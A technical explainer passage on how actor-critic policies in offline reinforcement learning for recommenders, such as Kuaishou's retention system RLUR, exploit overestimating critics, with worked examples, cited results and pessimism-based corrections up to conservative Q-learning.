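# Critic exploitation and overestimation in offline reinforcement learning for recommenders

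## How a recommender learns from logs, and what a retention critic predicts

A recommender system chooses which items, such as videos, songs or articles, a person sees on a platform. Some platforms tune theirs by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for acting from the rewards that follow its actions. The program often learns from records of past use rather than by trial on live users. A second learned function, the critic, predicts how well each possible action would turn out in the long run. The critic overestimates when it predicts a better result than the rule would really obtain. Critic exploitation occurs when the rule drifts toward actions that score well only because the critic's predictions about them are wrong. A platform that wants its users back sooner can then end up serving a mix of content that users don't rate highly, despite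 its high critic scores.

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) built RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention) for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, to shorten the time until a user opens the app again. Their paper, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describes a system that illustrates all the parts of this problem.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

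*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step, a program observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The state then changes to *s′*. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

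In a recommender, the state is what the platform knows about the user at a given moment. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Tencent, uses profile features such as age and location and the user's reactions to the last 500 videos watched. The action determines what the user sees next, and the reward comes from what the user then does. The user's reaction becomes part of the history, so each recommendation changes later states.

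Conventional ranking models leave out this chain and predict only the reaction to one item or one list. Cai and colleagues argue that such models cannot optimise retention, because a return visit results from many interactions and there is no clear way to divide the credit among them.

A critic is an attempt to get around that. It is a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward after action *a* in state *s*, on the assumption that the policy makes every later choice. A retention critic is one whose reward is users coming back. No log contains the total future reward directly, so the usual training method relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action now should equal the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what the policy does next:

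Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), on average over what might happen.

For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side, called the Bellman target, and moves the critic's prediction on the left slightly toward it. The target includes a prediction by the same critic, so the critic learns partly from its own output and not only from observations. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets a critic predict months ahead without months of data on every user.

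The policy is a second network, the actor, and an actor-critic method alternates between training the two. It first draws a batch of recorded steps and moves the critic toward its targets. Then it takes only the states from a batch, has the actor produce an action for each, and adjusts the actor so that the critic rates those actions higher. Levine and colleagues' pseudocode includes a warning not to use the recorded actions in this second step. This matters because the actor's training depends on the critic's ratings of actions that may not appear in the logs, and recorded rewards correct the critic only at actions the platform took.

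### Why platforms train on logs

In the textbook version of this loop, the new policy then acts in the world and its experience joins the data. Offline reinforcement learning omits this stage. The program must learn the best policy it can from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, with no new interaction during training. The policy that was running when the platform recorded the log is called the behaviour policy. On a large platform, it is usually a mixture of policies, because several versions of a recommender serve users at once.

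Recommenders suit this approach because the data already exist. A platform collects them simply by recording what users do, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*. Kuaishou's main feed has more than 400 million daily users, who stay for more than two hours on average, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on how that feed re-ranks its videos.

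The other reason is that learning by trial can be slow and means trying bad actions as well as good ones on real people. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion*, report that at Tencent News the usual way of exploring, which adds random noise to the policy's actions, often takes five days or more to gather enough data for one round of training. They also report that unusual actions hurt the user's experience and drive some users away.

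Logs are also limited because they only record what happened after the recommendations the platform made, while training is meant to find better ones. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. For a recommender, the question is what a user would have done after a different recommendation.

Kuaishou kept training RLUR for months after launch on data that RLUR's own policy helped produce, so the system is not strictly offline. But the reward for a session arrives hours or days after the session ends, and Cai and colleagues say this delay makes the gap between the current policy and the behaviour policy much larger than in reinforcement learning for games. They added a penalty to limit the effect. RLUR is still vulnerable to overestimation in the same way as a strictly offline system, although its log is more recent.

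### Choosing items and choosing weights

Recommender systems differ in what they treat as an action, and the most obvious choice is the item itself. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou model that generates the recommended videos directly. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to retrieval, the stage that picks candidates from the whole catalogue, to maximize the total reward of a session. When each item is an action, the set of possible actions is as large as the catalogue, and any one user has seen only a small fraction of it.

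RLUR and the Tencent systems act later in the pipeline. Liu and colleagues describe the stages on Tencent News. Candidate generation first cuts millions of items down to thousands. A prediction model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to click, like or share it and how long the user will watch. Finally, fusion combines these predictions into one score and sorts the candidates by it. In these systems, the action is the set of fusion weights, which determine how much each predicted reaction counts. Instead of choosing videos directly, the policy sets these weights for each user and request, such as how much a probable comment counts relative to a probable long view.

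Suppose video A has a predicted score of 0.8 for a long view and 0.1 for a comment, and video B has 0.3 and 0.5. With weights of 2 on long views and 1 on comments, A scores 1.7 and B scores 1.1. With weights of 1 and 3, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.8. The order flips even though the videos and the user are the same. Changing the weights reorders the rest of the candidate list in the same way, so a few numbers control the item mix, which is the proportions of different kinds of content that the user sees.

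The fusion formulas are more similar than they look. Zhang and colleagues add up weighted logarithms of the predictions. Liu and colleagues raise each prediction to a power and multiply the results, which ranks the candidates in the same order as a weighted sum of logarithms. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for Kuaishou's video search, makes the weights sum to one and keeps each between a minimum and a maximum so that no single objective dominates.

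Fusion weights are convenient for reinforcement learning because there are few of them and they vary continuously. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), another retention paper co-written by Kuaishou staff, cites the size of the item catalogue as the reason for using a short vector of numbers as the action. *GRADE* (2025) names deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, as the foundation for this kind of work. RLUR's retention critic follows the same method. But a weight vector's effect is indirect, because it depends on which candidates are in the pool and on the scores the prediction models give them. A critic that rates weights therefore has to learn these influences as well as the user's behaviour.

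### RLUR's two critics

In RLUR, a session starts when the user opens the app and ends when the user leaves. During a session the app makes a series of requests, each of which returns six videos and counts as one step of the decision problem. The state includes the user's profile, the videos from the previous three requests and the user's reactions to them, the context of the current request, and the features of the candidate videos.

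The action is a list of eight weights, each between 0 and 4. They apply to eight predictions: watch time, short view, long view, like, follow, forward, comment, and a visit to the creator's page. The ranking formula is a plain weighted sum. For a video with predictions x₁ to x₈,

score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈,

and the six highest scores win. In live use the actor outputs a mean and a variance, and the system draws the weights from the corresponding bell curve, so two identical requests can get slightly different weights.

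The reward is the return time, the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. It attaches to the last request only, and every earlier request in the session gets a reward of zero. Cai and colleagues want this quantity small, summed over all future sessions. The retention critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the Bellman target:

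[ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ) ]², summed over the recorded steps.

The discount factor is 1 between requests in the same session and 0.95 from one session to the next, so a return time five sessions ahead has a weight of about 0.77. Discounting every request by the same factor below 1 would give later sessions too little weight. At 0.95 per request, and assuming 20 requests per session, the same return time would have a weight of about 0.006 and almost no effect on the critic's estimate.

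If a user always comes back after exactly 10 hours and the discount is 0.95, the discounted sum of all future return times is 10 / (1 − 0.95), or 200 hours, and a perfect critic would predict 200 at every request. At the last request of a session, the target is the observed 10 hours plus 190 hours, which is 0.95 times the critic's prediction for the next session. At every earlier request, the observed part is zero and the target is the critic's prediction for the following request. So even at the last request, only one twentieth of the target is measured. The rest is bootstrapped from the critic's own predictions, because a discount of 0.95 gives a lot of weight to later sessions.

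Raw hours turned out to be too noisy to use as they stand, and Cai and colleagues replaced them with a ratio of the actual return time to a predicted one. To get the prediction they take the 60th percentile of return times as a threshold and train a classifier to estimate the chance that a user returns sooner than that. By Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, the expected return time is at least the threshold multiplied by the chance of exceeding it. That lower bound serves as the prediction. The reward is then

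r = actual return time / ( chance of exceeding the threshold × threshold ), with 3 as its maximum.

Suppose the threshold is 10 hours. A heavy user with a 75% chance of returning within that time has a predicted return time of 2.5 hours, so an actual gap of 5 hours gives a reward of 2, which is bad. An occasional user with a 20% chance has a predicted return time of 8 hours, so the same gap gives a reward of about 0.6, which is good. The critic therefore predicts how late users will return relative to their own habits, rather than the number of hours they will be away.

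The cap at 3 keeps rare long absences from outweighing everything else, but it also discards information. For the heavy user in this example, the ratio reaches 3 at seven and a half hours, so absences of nine hours and nine days both count as 3. With rewards between 0 and 3 and a discount of 0.95 between sessions, the true total must be between 0 and 60. A wrong estimate within that range can't be identified from its value alone.

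A reward that comes once per session provides little information, so RLUR has a second critic for immediate feedback. Its reward at each request is the watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares on the six videos. Cai and colleagues add a novelty bonus to this reward. They train one network to copy the output of a fixed, random network, and the bonus is the size of the mismatch between the two, which is larger for viewing histories that seldom occur in the data. The bonus draws the policy toward unfamiliar users and situations, where the critics have had the fewest examples to learn from.

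The actor minimises a combination of the two:

actor loss = λ₁ × (predicted return time) − λ₂ × (predicted immediate feedback).

Both λ weights are 1.0 in the live system, but the two critics may still have unequal influence because one sums ratios capped at 3 and the other sums seconds of watch time.

Cai and colleagues justify the second critic by the positive correlation between immediate feedback and retention. Data from other platforms support this only in part. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied Pinterest, an app for collecting images. They found that the median return time was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions above a 20-minute threshold than after sessions below it, a result they describe as observational. In the same data, clicks were positively associated with later activity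 when the researchers ranked each day against the user's own past, but negatively associated when they measured clicks per item shown. Saves were positively associated under both measures. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta go further, arguing that short-term engagement often fails to predict continued use. An actor with RLUR's loss can therefore go wrong in two ways, by relying on a faulty prediction of users' return or by increasing watch time that does nothing to bring users back.

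### The reversed sign

Most writing on overestimation assumes that a higher Q-value is better, which is where the term comes from. RLUR's retention critic, however, predicts return time, which the actor tries to minimize. An overoptimistic retention critic therefore predicts return times that are too short, which is numerically an underestimate. The actor moves toward the weights with the shortest predicted return time, whether or not users actually return sooner.

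Higher values are better for the critic that predicts immediate feedback, so an optimistic prediction, meaning one better than the truth, is too high, whereas an optimistic prediction of return time is too low. This difference also affects the remedies. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train two critics of satisfaction and use the lower of the two predictions because it is more cautious. For return time, the cautious choice would be the higher one.

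### Satisfaction within a session is an easier target

Much of the evidence about overestimating critics in recommenders comes from Tencent, where the critics predict satisfaction within a single session rather than retention. Zhang and colleagues define the reward of each step as a weighted sum of signals such as play time, share of the video watched, likes, shares and comments, and their critic predicts the total until the user leaves. Liu and colleagues do much the same, with credit for any video that the user watches for more than 10 seconds. Both teams set the weights according to how each behaviour relates to time spent in the app. This gives the reward some connection to longer-term use, but the critics still predict only to the end of the session.

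These critics use the same bootstrapping and actor-critic loop as RLUR and rate the same kind of action, but they also receive a measured reward at every request. If the logs contain the relevant actions, those rewards provide evidence against a satisfaction critic's error within minutes. Applying a result from Tencent to a retention critic is therefore partly guesswork, and it is safer to assume that the retention critic is less reliable.

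One reason is that return times arrive hours or days late, and by then the policy has changed. They are also scarce. Wang and colleagues found that among Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% went on to be active on three or more days in both of the following weeks. A model with a large set of behavioural features could identify those users only moderately well, scoring between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

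Factors other than the recommendations also affect whether users return. Cai and colleagues mention social events and the difference between weekdays and weekends. They also note that active users return more whatever the recommender does, so they trained separate policies for highly active and less active users. Xue and colleagues measured how much return rates can drift on a live short-video platform. They looked only at the first interaction of each session, to limit the influence of the recommendations, and found that the average chance of a user returning the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in another.

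The effect of recommendations is tiny by comparison. *SWIM* reports a week-long test in which replacing the component that picks the final list in Kuaishou's main feed raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives gains of 0.05% and 0.08% on two versions of the app for a system that replaced most of the pipeline. These experiments could detect such small gains because they compared two groups of users over the same week. A critic that learns from logs has no matched group for comparison. Unless the state contains the cause of a good week, the critic may credit that week to whichever weights were in use then.

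The tests also compare whole systems over many days, whereas a critic has to estimate the effect of one choice at one request. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a study of podcast recommendations at Spotify, compare this to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's health over a lifetime. Credit is also hard to assign. If a listener is still following a show after 60 days, the reason might be the recommendation that introduced it or the later ones that brought it up again, and the first may have been worth making only because the later ones followed. Maystre and colleagues got a usable long-term critic from logs by making the strong assumption that lasting use comes from habits with particular shows. In their illustrative experiments, this reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic critic.

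## How a policy comes to exploit an overoptimistic critic

A critic that learns from scarce, late and noisy return times overestimates some actions and underestimates others. If a platform used the critic's predictions only to forecast retention, many of these errors would cancel out. But training uses the predictions to choose actions, which favours the actions that the critic overestimates.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

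Suppose ten actions would work equally well, and the critic's score for each has a random error that averages zero. The highest score probably has a positive error, so it is too high on average, even though the ten scores together are not. This is called maximisation bias. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it.

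Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, first worked out what this does to reinforcement learning. They studied Q-learning, a method that has no actor and puts the highest prediction for the next state into the Bellman target. If *n* actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, each target is too high by an average of

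γ · ε · (n − 1) / (n + 1).

With five actions and a discount of 0.95, that is about 0.63ε.

Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing as candidates are added. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems*, use an approximation for *n* scores with mean μ and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ:

expected highest score ≈ μ + σ · Φ⁻¹( (n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25) ).

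Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The highest of 10 scores is about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.8 too high. Gao and colleagues point out that recommenders usually have more than 10,000 candidate items.

These figures are probably too high for a real critic, because it tends to make similar errors about similar items. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on overestimation that does not assume independent errors. If *m* actions are equally good, and the errors in their scores sum to zero and have a mean square of *C*, the highest score is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions with a root-mean-square error of one point, it is too high by at least a third of a point.

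The bias also depends on how close the actions' true values are. Thrun and Schwartz found that it is largest when all actions are equally good, and that it vanishes when the best action's advantage is larger than the errors could offset. Retention critics are probably close to the first case. Replacing a component of Kuaishou's feed changed retention by only a few hundredths of a percent, so two similar settings of the fusion weights are likely to differ by much less than the critic's error on either.

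For RLUR's return times the signs are reversed, but the rest of this section uses the usual convention, in which higher is better.

### Predictions where the logs are empty

A neural network returns a number for any input, including actions that never occur in the logs. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and give three causes. The logs may contain nothing similar to the action. They may contain too few records of what followed it, which makes the average over next states inaccurate. Or the relevant records may have little influence on training, because training weights each situation by how often it occurs in the logs rather than how often the new policy would produce it.

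In a recommender, the critic may overrate users' interest in items that rarely appear in the logs, as Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*. It could equally underrate them, since extrapolation errors skew toward overestimation only once something selects the highest predictions.

Overestimation can occur even without noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver gave ten actions the same true value in each state and fitted a separate polynomial for each action to exact values at a few sampled states, with different states missing for each action. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial passed through all its sample points but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimation worse.

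An invented example shows how a critic can be accurate on the logs and badly wrong elsewhere. Let *w* be the share of a feed that consists of one type of content, and suppose the true chance that a user returns the next day is

0.60 + 0.2w − 0.25w².

Some of this content helps retention, but too much drives people away. Retention peaks at 0.64, when the content's share is 0.4. The platform has only tried shares between 0.1 and 0.3, spread evenly, and has enough users to average out the noise. A linear critic trained on this data predicts retention of roughly 0.609 + 0.1w, where w is the share.

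| Share *w* | True retention | Critic's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (in the logs) | 0.6300 | 0.629 | −0.001 |
| 0.3 (edge of the logs) | 0.6375 | 0.639 | +0.002 |
| 0.4 (true best) | 0.6400 | 0.649 | +0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.6175 | 0.679 | +0.062 |
| 1.0 | 0.5500 | 0.709 | +0.159 |

Within the logged range, the critic's error never exceeds 0.002. At a share of 1, the critic predicts retention of about 0.71, but the true value is 0.55. More logs from the same range would produce the same line. A real critic is more flexible and could pick up the slight curve between 0.1 and 0.3, but many curves fit that range about equally well and diverge widely outside it.

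### Errors that return through the targets

So far the errors concern a single prediction, but bootstrapping carries them from one step to another. If every step adds the same optimistic bias *b*, the total bias *B* must satisfy B = b + γB, and so

B = b / (1 − γ).

A bias of *b* at each step adds up to 20*b* with a discount of 0.95. With a discount of 1, the error doesn't shrink as it passes from one step to the previous one, so the total grows with the number of steps. RLUR uses a discount of 1 within a session and 0.95 between sessions. Assuming 20 requests per session, a bias of *b* at each request adds up to 20*b* over a session and 400*b* over all future sessions. An error of 0.01 per request would become an error of 4 in a total that must lie between 0 and 60. This is a bad case, since errors of mixed sign would partly cancel, but selecting the actions with the highest estimated values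 tends to give the errors the same sign.

In the content example, suppose a policy sets the share to 1 every day, and a critic predicts the total of daily retention with a discount factor of 0.95. The true total is 0.55 × 20, or 11, but the critic predicts about 14.2. This error also spreads to actions that the logs cover well. For a share of 0.2 today followed by the same policy, the target is 0.629 + 0.95 × 14.2, or about 14.1, while the true value is about 11.1. The critic was trained on a lot of data at 0.2, but its estimate there is still about 3 too high because the target includes its prediction for a share of 1.

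Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe this as a recursion. The error for an action is at most the new error from the current update plus γ times the largest expected error among the actions available next. They expect the new error to be high for actions outside the logs, because training never directly reduces it there. They trained an actor-critic method on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative, but the critic's predictions were large and positive, even with larger logs. Levine and colleagues note that returns in the same experiment first improved and then fell sharply as training continued, which looks like overfitting except that more data did not prevent it.

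The same build-up appeared in Thrun and Schwartz's experiments with a simulated robot that earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. No true value could be higher than 1, yet one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more. Even their most successful method failed to learn when they raised the discount factor to 0.98.

The formula b / (1 − γ) assumes that errors only add up. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of the theory, explains that they can also multiply, because a critic that generalises from a wrong target may magnify the mistake at every step. If the critic is a weighted sum of *d* features and the task has *H* steps, learning a good policy can take on the order of (d/2)^H records in the worst cases, even if the logs cover every feature. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion records. Real recommenders may not resemble these worst cases, but the result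 shows that a large log is not guaranteed to be enough.

### The actor moves toward the errors

Q-learning picks the highest-rated action directly. An actor only adjusts its output a little at a time, so it was less obvious that maximisation bias would apply. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does. They compared two small updates of the same policy. The actual update follows the critic's slope. The ideal update follows the slope of the true value, which nobody knows during training. For small enough steps,

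critic's score of actual update ≥ critic's score of ideal update ≥ true value of ideal update ≥ true value of actual update.

The first inequality holds because the actual update takes the direction that raises the critic's score fastest. The last holds because the ideal update takes the direction that raises the true value fastest. The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't underrate the ideal update on average. Together they mean that the critic overrates the policy that training actually produces.

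One update may add very little overestimation, but the new policy then chooses the actions for the next Bellman targets, so a bad action with a high rating can raise the ratings that led the policy to choose it. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger tested for this on two simulated walking robots, using deep deterministic policy gradient, the method that RLUR's retention critic follows. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the returns the policy earned over 1,000 episodes, and found clear overestimation even though the robots were collecting new data throughout.

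In the content example, the critic's score rises with the share at a constant slope of 0.1, so the actor keeps raising the share until it reaches 1. True retention rises from 0.63 to 0.64 as the share goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then falls. Past a share of about 0.61, the policy's true retention is lower than the average in the logs it learned from.

Stopping at 0.3, the edge of the logs, would give 0.6375, which is 0.0025 below the best possible result, compared with a loss of 0.09 at the end of the actor's path. The loss from stopping is small only because of the numbers chosen. If true retention had kept rising up to a share of 0.9, the straight line would have predicted it well, and stopping at 0.3 would have missed most of the gain.

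In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) tested how an actor performs as it gets more freedom to depart from logged actions. They ran a standard method, whose actor balances the critic's score against distance from logged actions, on nine simulated locomotion tasks. The mean task score was 66.6 when distance counted heavily, 41.9 when it counted less and 19.3 when it counted least. The researchers placed the boundary between the first two groups at the method's best setting, which made some decline certain, but not a decline this large.

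They also trained a critic using only logged actions in its targets, which kept the actor's choices out of its training. Actors that followed its scores still lost their gains at the loosest settings, which suggests that extrapolation error alone can mislead an actor. Bootstrapping from the actor's own choices makes the problem worse, but the straight-line critic in the example misleads the actor when predicting just one day ahead.

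### No new feedback

If a policy acts in the world while it learns, overestimation partly corrects itself. The policy tries the overestimated action, the result is worse than predicted, and the critic's next update lowers the estimate. The error may even be useful, because it leads the policy to try actions it would otherwise have missed. In offline learning, the policy never tries the action, so the estimate stays too high.

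In their paper on fixed logs, Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect of this feedback by training two copies of the same algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. One copy controlled the robot, while the other learned from the same growing set of records but never chose an action. The second copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first copy's remained stable. The first copy's mistakes led to records that corrected them, but those records didn't cover the different mistakes the second copy made.

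In another test, the log held a million steps from an expert. The learner could have done well by copying the expert, but it soon began to choose actions the expert never took, which the critic had overrated. It failed to learn the task. A third log contained much more varied behaviour, but the critic's estimates were still highly unstable.

Training repeatedly on the same log has a further effect, which Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, call iterative error exploitation. They make the simplifying assumption that the log fixes the critic's error at each state and action, whatever the policy. The critic's prediction for a policy then splits into two parts:

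predicted value = true value + discounted sum of the critic's errors along the policy's path.

The critic's overestimates act like extra rewards that exist only in the critic. Each round of training finds a policy that collects more of them, usually by moving further from the logged data, because the errors are larger for recommendations the logs cover poorly. Eventually the overestimates can outweigh the real rewards in the critic's estimate of the policy's value.

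Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has one good square, with a reliable reward of 1, and many bad ones, whose rewards average −0.5 but vary widely. In a log of 100 walks, a few bad squares look good by chance. One round of policy improvement often works better than several, because later rounds reuse the same misleading rewards and spread the resulting overestimates across the grid.

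Their most direct evidence comes from a simulated running task. During training, they compared the critic's predictions with the returns the policy obtained. They then trained new critics from scratch on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The new critics also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the logs, but they didn't have the same bias toward overestimation. Poor coverage can explain why both kinds of critic were inaccurate, but not why the original critic was so much more optimistic. The policy had been optimising against the original critic and not the new ones.

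Repeated training can help, because it spreads real information as well as errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that several rounds often beat one when the data came from a robot acting at random and so covered many actions. Logs from a recommender that already works well are probably more like the narrow data on which one round did better.

RLUR is only partly offline. If its policy drifts to bad weights, new return times can eventually correct the critic, but only after real users have received the recommendations those weights produce.

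### When overestimation does no harm

A critic can be far too optimistic without misleading the actor. Suppose the critic in the content example had the right curve but added 0.05 to every prediction. It would overestimate retention at every share, including those in the logs, but the actor would still stop at 0.4 because only the slope of the critic's score affects it, and adding a constant does not change the slope. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver note that in Q-learning, too, if all values are too high by the same amount, the order of the actions is unchanged and the policy should be no worse.

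Exploitation requires errors that differ between actions, but it doesn't require overestimation. Subtracting 0.2 from every prediction of the straight-line critic makes it underestimate retention at every share, including a share of 1, where it predicts 0.509 and the true value is 0.55. The actor still goes to 1 because the critic underestimates retention least there.

Bootstrapping tends to turn errors that look uniform across actions into uneven ones. Van Hasselt's 2010 paper gives an example in which Q-learning plays roulette with a discount of 0.95. The player can choose among 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose about five cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates with one common learning schedule, the algorithm valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better schedule, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64. The errors are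 almost identical across the bets, so they hardly affect which bet looks best. But each bet leads to another turn, and its target includes the highest inflated value at that turn. Walking away ends the game, so its value stays at the correct zero, and a player who followed these values would never leave.

A recommender has no exit whose value the critic estimates correctly, but some of its actions lead to situations that are common in the logged data and others lead to rare ones. If the critic overestimates the value of the rare situations more, it also overestimates the value of the actions that lead to them.

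Experiments on Atari games provide evidence that uneven errors harm performance. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tracked the predictions of DQN, a form of Q-learning with a deep network. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began. The researchers then used one network to pick the next action and another to rate it. The predictions became much more accurate, and scores on several games improved substantially.

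The size of the gap between predicted and actual retention is therefore a poor guide to whether a critic will produce a bad policy. A critic that is 0.05 too high everywhere can still lead to the best policy, and lowering all its predictions by the same amount would not change that policy. The worst policy can come from a critic that is accurate to within 0.002 on every logged action. A useful correction has to lower the predictions for some actions more than others, and the actions that need it most are those with the least logged data.

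## First view: lower the critic's estimates where the logs are thin

The most direct correction, called pessimism, is to lower each of the critic's predictions by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about that action. Its supporters accept that a critic will be wrong about unfamiliar actions, and they try to make it underrate those actions rather than overrate them. When the critic overrates an unfamiliar action, the policy moves toward it and no new data corrects the mistake. Underrating the action keeps the policy on something the logs cover, so at worst the platform misses an improvement.

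### Why one well-covered policy is enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, starts with a single choice among several actions. The logs yield an estimated average reward for each action and a confidence interval around it. Choosing the action with the highest estimate is safe only if there are enough records of every action, because a rarely tried action can have the highest estimate by chance. The pessimistic rule is to choose the action whose interval has the highest lower bound.

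Suppose every interval contains the true value. The chosen action is then worth at least its own lower end, which is at least as high as the lower end for the best action. So

loss ≤ true value of the best action − lower end of its interval.

Only the uncertainty about the best action appears in this bound. Poor estimates of other actions do no harm if there is plenty of data on the best one.

*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) uses a standard lower bound for clicks that subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from the observed click rate, where *n* is the number of times the platform showed the item and δ is the accepted chance of error. An item that was shown once and clicked has an observed rate of 1, while an item with 500 clicks from 1,000 showings has a rate of 0.5. With δ at 5%, their lower bounds are −0.22 and 0.46, so the second item ranks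 higher.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this rule to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step and does three things at each one:

1. It fits a model to the recorded steps that predicts the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. For every state and action, it computes a margin *b*, wide enough that the true target very probably lies within *b* of the prediction.
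3. It subtracts *b*, picks the action with the highest remaining value in each state, and passes that value back to the step before.

The penalties travel back through the targets just as overestimates do. A common action that leads to an unfamiliar situation therefore loses value too.

If the margins hold, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

2 × (discounted sum of the margins *b* along the comparison policy's path).

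The factor of 2 is there because a prediction may already be too low by *b* before the algorithm subtracts another *b*. The comparison policy can be the best possible policy or, if the logs contain little data on it, the best policy they cover well.

The standard measure of coverage compares how often the policy would produce each state and action with how often that pair occurs in the logs, and takes the largest ratio of the first to the second. If a policy would choose some setting of the fusion weights half the time, and that setting makes up 1% of the logs, the ratio is 50. Guaranteeing the same accuracy through the error bound then takes 50 times as many records as with a ratio of 1. Without pessimism, the bound depends on the largest ratio among all the policies that training might produce. Jiang and Xie describe a task in which every sequence of choices leads to a different state.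 With ten actions and six steps there are a million sequences, and whatever the log contains, at least one policy has a ratio of a million or more.

Jin and colleagues show that pessimism can remove only part of the loss. Their penalty eliminates the part that comes from irrelevant actions looking good by chance, which they call spurious correlation. The rest comes from missing data about the best policy, and no algorithm can make up for that. For problems with a linear structure, they prove that no other method could do much better with the same log.

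They also point out that the penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed. A pessimist would subtract RLUR's novelty bonus, but Kuaishou has some reason to add it, since the company sees the results and can learn from them.

The guarantee is relative, so it is of little use when the logs are narrow. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that poor coverage can make such a guarantee vacuous, however simple the task. Steier advises estimating coverage before deployment and, if it is poor, holding back the new policy until more data arrive.

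The theory behind pessimism is harder to apply to neural networks. In the simplest setting, where the program keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, the margin can be calculated from the number of records. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to the number of steps in the task divided by the square root of that number. A network has no such count, because each prediction draws on records of many different actions. A common substitute treats the network's last layer as the features of a linear model, but Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee. The proof also requires the policy to choose the best action in each state separately. An actor is a single network for all states, so a change that improves its action in one state can worsen it in another. Jiang and Xie describe handling such actors efficiently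 as an open problem. The case for pessimism in a system like RLUR therefore depends more on experiments than on proof.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, avoids computing a margin at all. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training loss:

α × ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions ) + ½ × average squared Bellman error.

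The last part is ordinary critic training. The first part pushes predictions down for actions the policy favours and up for actions in the logs, and α sets how hard it pushes. If the critic can store a separate number for every state and action, and the logs contain every action at least occasionally, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = Bellman target − α × ( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ),

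where π(a|s) is how often the new policy picks the action and π_β(a|s) is how often the behaviour policy did.

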